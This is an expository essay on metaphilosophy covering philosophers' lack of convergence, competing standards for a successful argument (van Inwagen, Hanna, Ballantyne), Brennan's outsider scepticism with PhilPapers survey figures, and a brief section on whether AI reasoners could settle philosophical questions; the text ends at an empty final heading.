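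Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, asks whether agreement would even be a good sign. Helton imagines two large, long-lived and busy communities of philosophers, one whose members broadly agree on the central questions and argue about details, and another whose members never agree for long. Helton finds it obvious that the first community falls short of the ideal in some way, while the second might be flourishing. Helton concludes that either agreement on these questions is at odds with good philosophy, or our present methods are so primitive that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge. The second possibility is more pessimistic than anything in Chalmers. The first does not help the case for reliability either, because when a question has only one true answer and the flourishing community is split among many, most of its members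 would be wrong.

### Seven explanations and what each implies

If Chalmers is right that philosophers have converged very little, the reason matters. They may reason badly, in which case their arguments deserve less trust. They may produce sound arguments that other philosophers fail to accept. Or they may not really be disagreeing about anything. The table sorts Chalmers's seven explanations by these possibilities.

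| Explanation | What it would mean if it were the whole story |
|---|---|
| Solved questions become new disciplines | Leaves the matter open, because the questions still in philosophy are a biased sample |
| There is no fact of the matter | The dispute is unreal, and neither side is right |
| The dispute is verbal | The dispute is unreal, and both sides may be right |
| Philosophical questions are far from any data | Arguments are probably unreliable, because false premises go uncorrected |
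| The profession discourages agreement | Sound arguments may fail to persuade |
| Human minds are biased or limited | Philosophers' reasoning is unreliable |
| Humans did not evolve to do philosophy | Philosophers' reasoning is unreliable |

Only three of the seven explanations count against philosophers' reasoning, and one of those does so less clearly than the others. A person who infers from the lack of convergence that philosophical arguments are unreliable is in effect assuming that these three are the main explanations. Chalmers thinks all seven may be partly right, and how much each contributes probably differs from one question to another.

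Philosophers most often explain the lack of convergence by saying that solved questions leave philosophy. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of it. When people find a way to settle a group of questions, they tend to set up a new field, and those questions stop counting as philosophical. Philosophy would then look unsuccessful however well philosophers reasoned, because the questions left in it would mostly be the unsettled ones.

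The view that philosophy's solved questions leave to become part of other fields has some merit, but it supports conceptual arguments less than it seems to. Physicists and psychologists settled their questions mainly by observation and experiment, so their successes are little evidence that armchair reasoning is reliable. Logic is a better example for the optimist. Chalmers adds that the new fields often left the original question unanswered, as when psychologists learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. Even if solved questions always leave philosophy, we still need to know why these particular ones have stayed.

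If there is no fact of the matter on a question, philosophers' failure to agree is unsurprising, because there is no truth for them to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics. If it is correct, nobody has missed the answer to a moral question, though everyone who claimed to have found an objective one was mistaken. But the question of whether there are objective moral facts would still have an answer, and philosophers disagree about that too. The same explanation could cover all philosophical disagreement only if no philosophical question had an answer, which Chalmers finds neither plausible nor attractive.

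In a verbal dispute, people use the same word for different things, so both sides can be right. A compatibilist might call an action free if it flows from the agent's own reasons, while an incompatibilist might call it free only if the agent is its ultimate source. Determinism could be compatible with the first kind of freedom but not the second, so both philosophers could have sound arguments and neither would have to be wrong. One way to test for this is to ask both sides to stop using the word "free" and see whether they still disagree. Often they do, for instance about whether people who are not the ultimate source of their actions can deserve punishment. Chalmers thinks verbal disagreement plays a significant part in many debates about free will and language, but is quite implausible as an explanation of disagreement about the mind–body problem.

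Philosophy's distance from data may help explain why philosophers don't converge. A false premise in engineering may be exposed when a bridge falls down, but false premises in metaphysics rarely have such visible consequences, so they can survive for centuries. This is a reason to expect more errors in philosophy, though it doesn't prove that any particular argument is unsound, since a premise that nobody can check may still be true. Mathematics is a problem for this explanation, because it is also far from observation, yet mathematicians can verify proofs and agree on the results. One could reply that axioms serve as the mathematicians' data, but Chalmers says we would then need to know why philosophers have nothing comparable.

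The philosophical profession may hinder agreement. Chalmers mentions the possibility that philosophers get more reward for disagreeing than scientists do, tolerate dissent more, or demand more before they accept a view. Any of these could keep philosophers from accepting a sound argument. Social pressure can also change beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. The analytic–synthetic distinction was unpopular for decades after Quine attacked it, and Chalmers thinks Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students contributed to this. By 2009, most philosophers accepted the distinction, so either the earlier fashion or the 2009 majority was mistaken. But scientists have careers and powerful supervisors too, so social pressure can't explain why philosophers agree less than scientists unless something about philosophical questions gives it more effect.

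The psychological explanation is the most damaging. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) develops a version of it, starting from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes independently on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if the people who agree are competent.

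Smith doubts that philosophers are competent in this sense on many questions, because of myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people two invented studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and one indicating that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favored their own view more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. Smith concludes that if philosophers read arguments in the same way, agreement among them would give us no reason to accept their view.

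Smith argues only that we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance, not that they do worse. Bias toward existing convictions is also a poor explanation for some of the disagreement. Few people have any conviction about Newcomb's problem before they first hear of it, yet they still disagree about it. And although myside bias makes a philosopher's judgment of arguments unreliable, a sound argument is still sound when biased readers dismiss it.

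Evolution alone doesn't explain why philosophy might not converge on answers. The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection did not make us good at philosophy because our ancestors gained nothing from being good at it. But they gained nothing from number theory either, and people are good at that. To explain the difference, we would need a psychological account of which mental weakness affects philosophy but not mathematics.

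Chalmers compares the missing explanation of why philosophers don't converge more to an account of a lock and a key. It would describe what is special about philosophical questions and what makes human minds or institutions a poor fit for them. He doesn't claim to have either part.

### Whether more intelligent beings could settle the questions

If philosophers fail to converge because of limits in human minds, better minds might succeed. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Van Inwagen reasons that some level of intelligence would be enough. Given how little progress we have made, we are unlikely to be far above that level, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at it, so we are probably below it. Chalmers is not convinced, because humans seem to be just barely intelligent enough to answer a vast range of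 scientific and mathematical questions. Perhaps we are intelligent enough for philosophy too, but will take longer to answer its questions.

He suggests that if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, people might enhance their own intelligence, or build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, which could then build others more intelligent still. Such beings might answer the big questions. This hope rests on a thesis he defends elsewhere, that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones.

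The benefit of greater intelligence depends on which of the seven explanations is right. Where bias is the problem, a reasoner without our biases could do better, and a patient one could untangle verbal disputes. If a question has no answer, a more intelligent reasoner could at most show us that. If nobody can check the premises, two superhuman reasoners might start from different ones and disagree as persistently as we do.

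By 2026 this was becoming a practical question. In July, Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reported Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that journals should reject papers written by AI. Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers don't have time to check everything, so they rely on evidence about the evidence. If a human expert chose the words, that is some reason to think a paper deserves attention, because, in his view, human experts "think differently and better" than language models.

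Several philosophers disagreed in the comments. Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. By analogy, Braham argued, a convincing AI answer to the problem of consciousness would be worth reading too. Four months later the first half of the comparison came true, which exposed a weakness in the analogy. Mathematicians did not have to trust Claude or Alpöge, because they could run the proof through a checker. No checker exists for a theory of consciousness, so a reader of an AI's theory would have to judge its premises for herself, with whatever biases she already has, or else trust the machine.

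Another commenter on Daily Nous said that before AI, they had assumed a difficult passage by a human philosopher would eventually make sense and be worth the effort of working out. They no longer had that confidence when a difficult passage was written by Claude. The problem would be much worse with a reasoner far more intelligent than any human, since its best arguments might be the ones that human readers found hardest to follow.

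There is little systematic research on how well AI does philosophy, and the study that Weinberg described is small. Even if AI systems came to agree about free will, there would be reason for caution, because Condorcet's theorem requires independent voters. A thousand copies of one model are hardly more independent than one voter counted a thousand times. Models from different companies are more independent, but they have learned from many of the same books, including those in which philosophers disagree about free will.

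## What counts as a successful philosophical argument

Van Inwagen thinks that every philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion fails. He can't mean that they are all unsound, because one of these two arguments must be sound: "There is a god, so there is a god" and "There is no god, so there is no god." Both are valid, and one has a true premise, but neither would help anyone decide what to believe. A successful argument has to do more than be sound, and philosophers disagree about what else it must do. The same body of arguments can contain almost no successes or a great many, depending on the standard.

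### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), van Inwagen first rejects two stricter standards for a successful argument. One requires the argument to convince every sane, rational person, and the other requires it to convert an ideally rational opponent. He thinks no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion could meet either standard.

He bases his own standard on an imagined debate in front of an audience. A proponent argues for a claim, an opponent raises every reasonable objection, and the listeners start with no leaning either way. Everyone is as intelligent, honest and skilled in philosophy as possible, and has unlimited time and patience. An argument succeeds if the proponent could use it to convince the "ideal agnostics" in the audience. The opponent does not have to give in, and the proponent may use premises that the opponent rejects.

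Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* that imagining ideal listeners keeps an argument's success from depending on who actually hears it. With real listeners, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would succeed with mathematicians and fail with politicians who couldn't follow it. But van Inwagen's ideal agnostics still share the common beliefs of our time and culture, some of which may be false. Van Inwagen accepts that an argument for the infinity of space might have succeeded with an eighteenth-century audience and would fail with a present-day one.

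Nobody can hold this debate, so van Inwagen relies on indirect evidence. He reasons that if a well-known argument could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have won wider agreement among real philosophers than any substantive thesis has. He therefore concludes that no well-known argument for a substantive thesis, such as the claim that free will is incompatible with determinism, meets his standard. He allows that there may be conclusive arguments for minor theses, such as the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

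### Whether the standard is too strict

Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly, in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), object to the standard. They also argue that even if it is right, disagreement among actual philosophers is not a good reason to think that no argument meets it. Chalmers agrees with this second point, because human beings are too far from ideal for their reactions to show what ideal reasoners would think. He suggests looking instead at competent agnostics, undecided people who reach a high standard of rationality that many real philosophers meet. The most able philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions as much as the rest, so he thinks few arguments for positive conclusions would persuade all competent agnostics. Much of van Inwagen's pessimism therefore holds even when arguments are not judged by their effect on an ideal audience.

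Their objection to the standard itself is that it excludes some arguments that ought to count as successes. If a plainly valid argument runs from a few generally known premises to a substantive conclusion, ideally rational people would know the premises and would already have drawn the conclusion, so there would be no ideal agnostics left to convert. Hu replies that someone can know two things without considering them together. Many people know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that mourners send flowers to graves, without having concluded that mourners send reproductive structures to graves. An ideal agnostic might likewise need an argument to bring the premises together. This reply works only if ideal agnostics have not already used their unlimited patience to consider every combination of things they know.

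Fischer and Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen dismisses the two stricter standards because no argument could meet them, then adopts one that he thinks no argument does meet. He could answer that his standard is reasonable and philosophers' arguments fall short of it. But then a particular argument's failure is not very interesting, since all its rivals have failed too. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest counting an argument as successful if it makes a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept the conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount. An argument that raised her confidence from 50% to 65% could then succeed while leaving her far from convinced.

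Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, points out that van Inwagen never settles how much evidence the agnostics should demand. Van Inwagen compares them to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. But juries have a special reason for caution, since they also decide whether to hold someone criminally liable. Agnostics who only want to know what to believe might settle for a conclusion that is clearly more likely than not. Hanna also doubts that all agnostics would react alike, because equally rational people can find different premises plausible. On Hanna's alternative, an argument succeeds if enough of the ideal audience would judge that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. The appropriate standard is the weakest one at which the argument could give someone knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true.

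Suppose that all philosophers know the arguments for some thesis and 70% accept it. Hanna thinks the dissent of the other 30% suggests that the arguments could be stronger, but not that they fail. This is reasonable, but the agreement of the 70% is not much evidence that the arguments succeed either if many of those philosophers held the view before they encountered the arguments.

Very strict standards may also undermine themselves. An argument that philosophical arguments must be beyond reasonable doubt would almost certainly be open to reasonable doubt. Similarly, if van Inwagen's claim that all arguments for substantive theses fail is itself substantive and true, then no argument for it can succeed. His argument could fail his own standard and still be sound, so this does not refute him. But anyone who accepts his conclusion because of his argument is relying on an argument that van Inwagen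 would have to call a failure.

John Keller thinks an argument can succeed for one person and fail for another. According to Almeida (2018), in *Being, Freedom, and Method*, Keller holds that an argument succeeds for a person if she knows that it is sound. Almeida wonders whether she could know this when ideal agnostics, who have the same evidence and reason better than she does, would not.

### One argument from two sides

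Chalmers calls an argument decisive if the community of actual philosophers treats its premises and steps as undeniable, or as deniable only by giving up a great deal. A few outliers may still reject them. He thinks philosophers have very few decisive arguments for surprising conclusions. He attributes this to premise deniability, meaning that an opponent can usually reject some premise without giving up much.

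The argument from evil, van Inwagen's main target, is a good example. Fischer and Tognazzini set out one version roughly as follows:

1. The world contains vast amounts of horrendous evil.
2. If there were a God, the world would not contain vast amounts of horrendous evil.
3. So there is no God.

An atheist may find premise 2 obvious, since a perfectly good being would want to prevent such evil and an all-powerful one could. Premise 1 is also hard to dispute, so she accepts the conclusion. A theist may be just as sure that God exists, perhaps because of another argument or a religious experience. She accepts premise 1 too, so she infers that premise 2 is false and that God must have some reason for allowing the evil. Both have reasoned validly. Philosophers say that one person's *modus ponens* is another's *modus tollens*. *Modus ponens* means accepting an "if" claim and its first part, and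 inferring the second part, while *modus tollens* means accepting the "if" claim but rejecting its second part, and so rejecting the first.

The argument shows that premise 1, premise 2 and the existence of God cannot all be true, so for someone certain of premise 1, the probabilities of the other two can add up to at most 100%. An atheist who gives premise 2 a probability of 90% can give God's existence at most 10%, and a theist who gives God's existence 90% can give premise 2 at most 10%. Logic limits the total but doesn't determine which of the two probabilities should be low.

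A theist who denies premise 2 should be able to suggest why God might allow so much evil. Van Inwagen tells a story in which God gave our remote ancestors free will, since love requires it, and they misused it and cut themselves off from God. God leaves terrible evils in place so that people will see what this separation means and have a motive to return freely. Van Inwagen claims only that ideal agnostics would say that, if there is a God, this story might be true for all anyone knows. They would then have no good reason to accept premise 2, and the argument would fail to convert them.

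Louise Antony replies that the story replaces one mystery with another, since it doesn't explain why God could not have avoided the consequences of the separation. She grants that some story might excuse God, but only as a bare possibility. Hanna observes that the story also depends on libertarian free will, which fewer than 14% of philosophers favored in the 2009 survey. If an ideal audience could be persuaded that this view is probably false, the story would lose much of its force. David Lewis wrote in a posthumously published paper that the argument from evil succeeds conclusively unless one sets unreasonably high standards for success.

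Van Inwagen expects the ideal agnostics to remain unconvinced, while Antony thinks the atheist wins the exchange. A theist who reviewed the essays in *Being, Freedom, and Method* thought that "only God has a real chance of knowing" what a truly ideal audience would conclude. So van Inwagen's standard does not avoid the problem of premise deniability, because a philosopher who rejects his verdict on an argument can deny his claim about the imaginary audience as easily as she can deny a premise.

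Chalmers says such exchanges usually lead to "sophisticated disagreement". Opponents of an argument learn what else they must believe to resist it, and they abandon the versions of their view that can't be defended while keeping the general view. Some theists give up the claim that God is all-powerful, and some incompatibilists, faced with Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black, stop requiring the ability to do otherwise. Adding more arguments seldom helps, since someone who can reject each argument without giving up much else they believe can usually reject them all.

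Arguments seem to persuade more people when commitments are weaker. Chalmers has the impression that he and Andy Clark persuaded more people that the mind can extend beyond the brain and body than he persuaded to give up physicalism. A premise that people can deny can still be true, and some people may know that it is. An argument that uses such a premise doesn't automatically beg the question, because the premise can have support independent of the conclusion.

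### The arguments that nearly everyone accepts

Chalmers looked for exceptions by running an informal internet poll that asked philosophers to name arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. The best-known candidate is Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is not just justified true belief, since a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right only by luck. Another is the argument against simple versions of utilitarianism, which seem to imply that a surgeon should kill a healthy person if the organs would save several patients. A third is the argument that logical behaviourism is wrong to identify mental states with patterns of behaviour, because a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any.

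Most of the nominated arguments have negative conclusions, and the three just described show why. Each attacks a general claim, which a single counterexample is enough to refute. Gettier didn't need to say what knowledge is. That would require ruling out every rival account, and usually further premises that other philosophers can deny. McGrath and Kelly's three examples of successful arguments also each use a counterexample to attack a philosophical thesis. One of the targets is act consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results.

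A few nominations had more positive conclusions. Descartes argued that he must exist because he was thinking, and Hilary Putnam argued that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. Some respondents named the argument from evil. But in 2009 only 51% of philosophers favored the view about mental content that Putnam's argument supports. Atheism is a clear majority view, but it also falls well short of near-universal support. Philosophers also still dispute at least one of the negative nominations, Frankfurt's argument. Since Chalmers asked for candidates and did not measure how many philosophers accept each one, his list probably overstates the number of decisive arguments.

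Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, questions whether the negative results are as minor as van Inwagen suggests. If philosophers had accepted since Plato that knowledge is justified true belief, refuting that view seems a substantial achievement. Ballantyne also points out that established scientific facts can imply philosophical theses. For example, astronomers have shown that the Earth rotates, which implies that there is motion, and Zeno denied that there is. A determined sceptic could reply that astronomers take the reality of motion for granted. Even if Ballantyne is right, theses like this one do not come close to settling whether we have free will.

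### Failing a standard and being unsound

For Ballantyne, a knockdown argument is one that a person could not reject without serious irrationality, provided she understood it and had no reason to doubt that she did. Such an argument might still have a false conclusion. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had seemingly overwhelming reasons to believe that light travels through the luminiferous ether, an invisible medium that does not exist. A knockdown argument might also persuade hardly anyone if its audience were biased.

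The table compares these standards with soundness.

| Standard for success | How a sound argument could fail it | How an unsound argument could pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all philosophers accept the premises and steps (Chalmers) | Many philosophers doubt a true premise | Nearly all accept a false premise |
| It would convert ideal agnostics (van Inwagen) | They lack enough evidence for a true premise | They share a false belief of their time |
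| It makes an agnostic more inclined to agree (Fischer and Tognazzini) | Its premise is no easier to believe than its conclusion | A false premise seems plausible to her |
| Enough of an ideal audience finds the evidence adequate (Hanna) | The evidence for a true premise is too weak | Good evidence supports a false premise |
| Rejecting it would be seriously irrational (Ballantyne) | A person can reasonably doubt a true premise | The best evidence of the day is misleading |
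| A person knows that it is sound (Keller) | She does not know that its premises are true | It cannot |

A sound argument can fail to meet every one of these standards. So even if van Inwagen is right that all arguments for substantive conclusions fail, it doesn't follow that most of them are unsound, let alone that their conclusions are false.

An argument's failure can still be evidence that it is unsound, but the strength of that evidence depends on who rejected it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the arguments on some topic are sound. If committed opponents reject 98% of the unsound ones and 95% of the sound ones, an argument they reject still has a 49% chance of being sound. Their rejection is almost no evidence, because they would probably have rejected the argument even if it were sound. If able agnostics reject 80% of the unsound arguments and only 40% of the sound ones, an argument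 they reject has a 33% chance of being sound. Nobody has measured the real rates, and the PhilPapers surveys can't provide them because they didn't cover respondents' earlier beliefs.

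## The argument from disagreement to unreliability

Someone with no philosophical opinions may wonder whether studying philosophy would give her true ones. She can look at what people who have already studied it came to believe, without having to decide what makes an argument successful. According to Brennan's *Scepticism About Philosophy*, what she finds should persuade her not to study philosophy.

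### Brennan's argument

Brennan's outsider is agnostic about most philosophical questions. She wants true answers and is equally concerned to avoid false ones, which makes 50% her break-even point. Give her one point for a true belief, minus one for a false belief, and nothing for having no belief. If studying a question gives her a true belief with probability p and a false one otherwise, her expected score is

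p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is more than one half. Someone who wanted truth and did not mind error at all should pick a doctrine at random, since a random pick is at least sometimes right.

Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, finds three premises in the argument. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Philosophers who are epistemic peers disagree widely about the answers to philosophical questions.
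2. An outsider cannot tell which of them is right, so the more they disagree, the less likely it is that their methods will lead her to the truth.
3. An outsider should give up her agnosticism only for a method that is more likely to give her a true answer than a false one.

Epistemic peers are people who have equal access to the evidence and are equally thoughtful, unbiased and so on. Brennan argues for outsider scepticism, the view that a person without philosophical beliefs should not adopt any by doing philosophy. He does not argue for insider scepticism, the view that philosophers should give up the philosophical beliefs they already have.

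Brennan compares philosophers to thousands of travellers at Dallas–Fort Worth airport who all want to go to São Paulo but board planes at random, without being told where any plane is going. A few hundred reach São Paulo and the rest land somewhere else. Philosophers are worse off, because the travellers at least find out where they are when they land. A philosopher who has reached the truth has no visibly better grounds for her view than her mistaken peers have for theirs, though each of them may think her own grounds are better.

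Brennan imagines ten rival theories of consciousness, only one of which is true. Each is supported by a tenth of the members of the American Philosophical Association, who are all peers. An outsider who expects to do as well as they have has a one in ten chance of being right. If accepting the true theory scores 1 and accepting a false one scores −1, her expected score is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, which is worse than the zero she would get by staying out of philosophy.

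Brennan's argument is weakest where it moves from the profession's record to the prospects of an agnostic student. Brennan assumes that she will pick up a theory at random, or with a probability that matches its following, and admits to having no good empirical account of how people form such beliefs. Real students have leanings. A Christian is more likely than an atheist to become a moral realist, and a graduate student at Harvard is more likely to become a Kantian than one at the Australian National University. Brennan's agnostic has no leanings, so she might judge the arguments better than most philosophers do, or she might read them all and remain agnostic. Brennan concedes that outsider scepticism would fail for people like her if they turned out to be reliable. To find out whether they are, someone would have to follow undecided students through their training.

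Philosophers' skill at refuting theories does not much help a philosopher pick the true one. If n theories survive and look equally likely, her chance of choosing the true one is 1/n, which is above one half only when a single theory is left. Refuted theories also come back in improved versions, as W. D. Ross's moral theory did.

### How many philosophers can be right

One part of the case needs no assumption about how people form beliefs. If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one of them is true, and only the people who chose that answer are right. So

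share who are right ≤ share who chose the most popular answer

If 40% of philosophers hold the most popular answer to a question, at least 60% do not hold the true answer, whichever answer is true. Similarly, when arguments support mutually incompatible conclusions, the share that are sound can be no larger than the share supporting the most common conclusion.

The table applies the ceiling to three questions from the 2020 survey, with figures from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. One question is about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no conscious experience. Respondents could say that zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not possible, or possible.

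| Question | Most popular answer | Chose it, alone or with others (%) | Chose it alone (%) | Other, including combinations (%) | Its share once "other" is left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.2 | 57.7 | 13.5 | 66.7 |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible | 36.5 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 47.2 |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics | 37.0 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 37.8 |

Few respondents combined answers on free will or zombies, so it hardly matters how one counts those who did. At most about 59.2% of respondents can be right about free will, and about 36.5% about zombies. In normative ethics, many respondents endorsed two or three theories. If the theories exclude one another, these respondents are not right, so at most 25.0% can be.

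Not everyone who gave an "other" answer is mistaken. On free will, PhilPeople counts 4.6% as undecided, 2.6% as holding an alternative view, 2.5% as finding the question too unclear, 2.2% as combining answers and 1.0% as thinking there is no fact of the matter. Undecided people hold no answer, true or false, so a ceiling of 59.2% does not imply that the remaining 40.8% believe something false. Leaving out the "other" group raises the ceiling to 66.7%, which is too generous, since people with alternative views can be wrong too.

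The truth could also lie among the "other" answers. In normative ethics, more respondents gave one of these answers than chose any single theory, but the answers cover many different positions. About 15% of respondents endorsed some combination of the three theories. Even if they all meant the same combination, they would be fewer than the 25.0% who chose virtue ethics alone.

On 16 of the 40 main questions, no answer had a majority. If only one answer to each question can be true, fewer than half of respondents hold the true answer on any of these 16. Where one answer did have a majority, most respondents could be right, but the majority doesn't guarantee that they are.

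These counts depend on how finely the survey divides the answers. If it asked only whether zombies are possible, respondents who call them inconceivable and those who call them conceivable but impossible would both say no, and together they make up 51.6% of respondents. Finer divisions lower the ceiling. For example, consequentialists agree that only results matter, but they disagree about whether to maximize pleasure or something else. So the ceiling is a firm limit for any question with a fixed list of answers, but it cannot give a single error rate for philosophy.

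The ceiling is also a best case. For an estimate, suppose the outsider thinks each answer is as likely to be true as its following is large, which is one of the possibilities Brennan considers. Suppose too that she will end up adopting each answer with that same probability. Her chance of being right is then the sum of the squared shares. For free will, leaving out "other", it is

0.667² + 0.211² + 0.122² ≈ 0.50

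The same calculation gives 37% for zombies and 34% for normative ethics. Studying free will would therefore be about as good as staying agnostic, and studying the other two would be worse. She could do better on free will by adopting the majority view without studying it, since on these assumptions that view has a 67% chance of being true. This figure depends on the assumption that popularity tracks truth, which a sceptic about philosophers has no reason to grant.

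### Disbelieving every answer

The philosopher Mark Walker thinks that when three or more answers compete and none has a majority, people should go beyond agnosticism and regard each one as probably false.

Walker's example uses rounded figures from the 2009 survey, with 26 deontologists, 24 consequentialists and 18 virtue ethicists. Each person believes one theory and disbelieves the other two. They gain one point for each correct attitude and lose one for each mistake. Walker assumes in the believers' favour that the most popular theory, deontology, is true.

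| Who | On deontology | On consequentialism | On virtue ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Consequentialist | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Virtue ethicist | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Someone who disbelieves all three | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The 68 philosophers average (26 × 3 − 24 − 18) / 68 = 0.53. If they all disbelieved all three theories, they would average 1.0, and if they all suspended judgement, they would score zero. If virtue ethics were true instead, their average would fall to 0.06 with their current beliefs, but would still be 1.0 if they disbelieved all three.

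If there are three theories and one is true, believers average 4s − 1, where s is the share of believers who are right. This average is above 1.0 only if s is more than one half, which is also Brennan's threshold.

It is easy to be accurate by disbelieving theories, though. If there were a hundred rival theories, someone who had read none of them could reject them all and be right 99 times. Walker's scoring gives as much credit for rejecting a false theory as for believing the true one. If believing the true theory earned more than about 2.2 points, the 68 philosophers would outscore the disbelievers even on Walker's own figures. The outsider wanted to know what makes an action right, and someone who only disbelieves three theories cannot tell her.

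### Whether the outsider could find the good philosophers

Brennan's argument treats philosophers as peers, and Seipel thinks this is reasonable for many disputes. Some philosophers, including Robert Audi, disagree, as Paár (2015) points out in *Disagreement, Self-Refutation and the Minority Report of the Meta-Skeptics*. A few philosophers may be much better judges than the rest, but that would help the outsider only if she could identify them.

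*Metaphilosophical Skepticism and its Discontents*, an online symposium on Syndicate, discusses a book by János Tőzsér. Tőzsér makes fun of philosophers who think they alone have found the truth, but he admits that one of them might have. She might have a compelling argument that everyone else fails to understand, a way of forming beliefs that happens to be reliable, or private evidence that she cannot put into words. He still would not trust her, because he thinks we would recognize such a person if she existed, just as we recognize a good chicken sexer, who sorts male chicks from female ones.

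We can tell that a chicken sexer is good because the chicks grow up and anyone can check their sex. We have no such check on metaphysicians, so we might well fail to notice an excellent one. This is a reason to doubt Tőzsér's confidence that there are none, but it does not help outsiders, who cannot defer to an expert they cannot identify.

Philosophers' answers to different questions are also correlated, so a philosopher who is wrong about one subject may be wrong about several related ones. In 2020 the strongest correlation that PhilPeople found between an answer on free will and an answer to another main question was 0.5. Suppose that half the profession is right on nine questions out of ten and the other half on only one. Half of all their answers would be right, so the group would look no more reliable than people tossing coins, even though half its members were very reliable.

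Jimmy Licon imagines philosophers arranged along a spectrum, from those whose philosophical beliefs are mostly true to those whose are mostly false. Licon's placement problem is that a philosopher has no good way to find her own position on it. Philosophers at the unreliable end have read the same books as those at the reliable end and seem, to themselves and others, to reason just as well. Licon concludes that a philosopher has some reason to withhold assent from philosophical claims, though other considerations could outweigh it.

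Connections between philosophers weaken the case for trusting majorities, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that people judge independently. They don't affect the ceiling, which depends only on counting.

In a reply to Brennan, which Brennan links to in the blog post *Is Philosophy Unreliable?*, Richard Yetter Chappell questions "philosophy" as a reference class. He points out that some groups of philosophers agree among themselves much more than the profession does. He suggests that one group may have better starting points than the others, so that its members reason reliably and know things the rest do not, even though no neutral test would single them out. Chappell accepts that this cannot help an outsider decide which group to join.

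Narrowing the class is also risky, because a group can define its method so narrowly that it always gives the same answer. Paár gives a mock example in which people become convinced of a theory by reading its supporters' papers often and uncritically. Everyone who used this method would agree, whether or not the theory was true.

### Whether the standard is too high

Seipel accepts that philosophers disagree widely and that outsiders are unlikely to do better, but thinks Brennan expects too much of reasoning. People can argue one another into agreement only if they already share enough beliefs. Nobody could defend continental drift to a person with no true beliefs about geology or fossils, and this is not a fault in geologists' methods.

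Seipel's main example is Peter Singer's argument about famine. Singer holds that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Most people agree that we should save a child from drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruins our clothes. But Singer's principle also implies that people in rich countries should give away far more than they do. Critics call that too demanding and want to weaken the principle, while Singer's followers keep it and say that ordinary opinion about luxuries is wrong. To settle the dispute, the two sides would need a shared conviction that they hold more firmly than the ones they disagree about, and they have not found one.

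Thomas Aquinas reached a similar conclusion from the premise that God provides material goods for everyone's needs. The argument had a good chance of producing agreement among people who already believed this premise. Seipel concludes that sceptics must show, case by case, that philosophers have enough in common to resolve their disagreement.

This is a good defence of philosophers against the charge of reasoning badly. It is much less help to the outsider, who will probably end up with a false belief whether the cause is bad reasoning or a bad starting point. Seipel grants that where starting points differ greatly, "it is not hard to see why an outsider might want to refrain". The remaining hope is that starting points can change, making agreement possible on some questions later.

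One can also question the 50% threshold. Paár notes that William James weighed truth against error differently from Brennan's agnostic. If a false belief costs c points and a true one earns one point, forming a belief is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 + c)

If c is one half, the threshold is one third, so the estimates of 37% for zombies and 34% for normative ethics would be just high enough for a person with those priorities.

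More fundamentally, she can assign each theory a probability instead of either believing one or having no view. Suppose that before studying she gives each of the ten theories of consciousness a probability of 10%, and that afterwards she gives one of them 40% and the other nine about 6.7% each. The Brier score, a common measure of such estimates where lower is better, adds up the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, counted as one for the true theory and zero for each of the others. If her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that theories she considers 40% likely are true 40% of the time, her expected score improves from 0.90 to 0.80. She has learned something, although she still should not believe any of the theories.

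Chappell also expects reflection to do at least slightly more good than harm, because it removes inconsistencies and because philosophers have solved at least some problems. But reflection may also leave people poorly calibrated. If studying philosophy tends to make people 90% sure of theories that are true 40% of the time, the outsider would be better off with the even probabilities she started with. Counting how many philosophers hold each answer cannot show whether reflection does more good or more harm.

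### People who already have views

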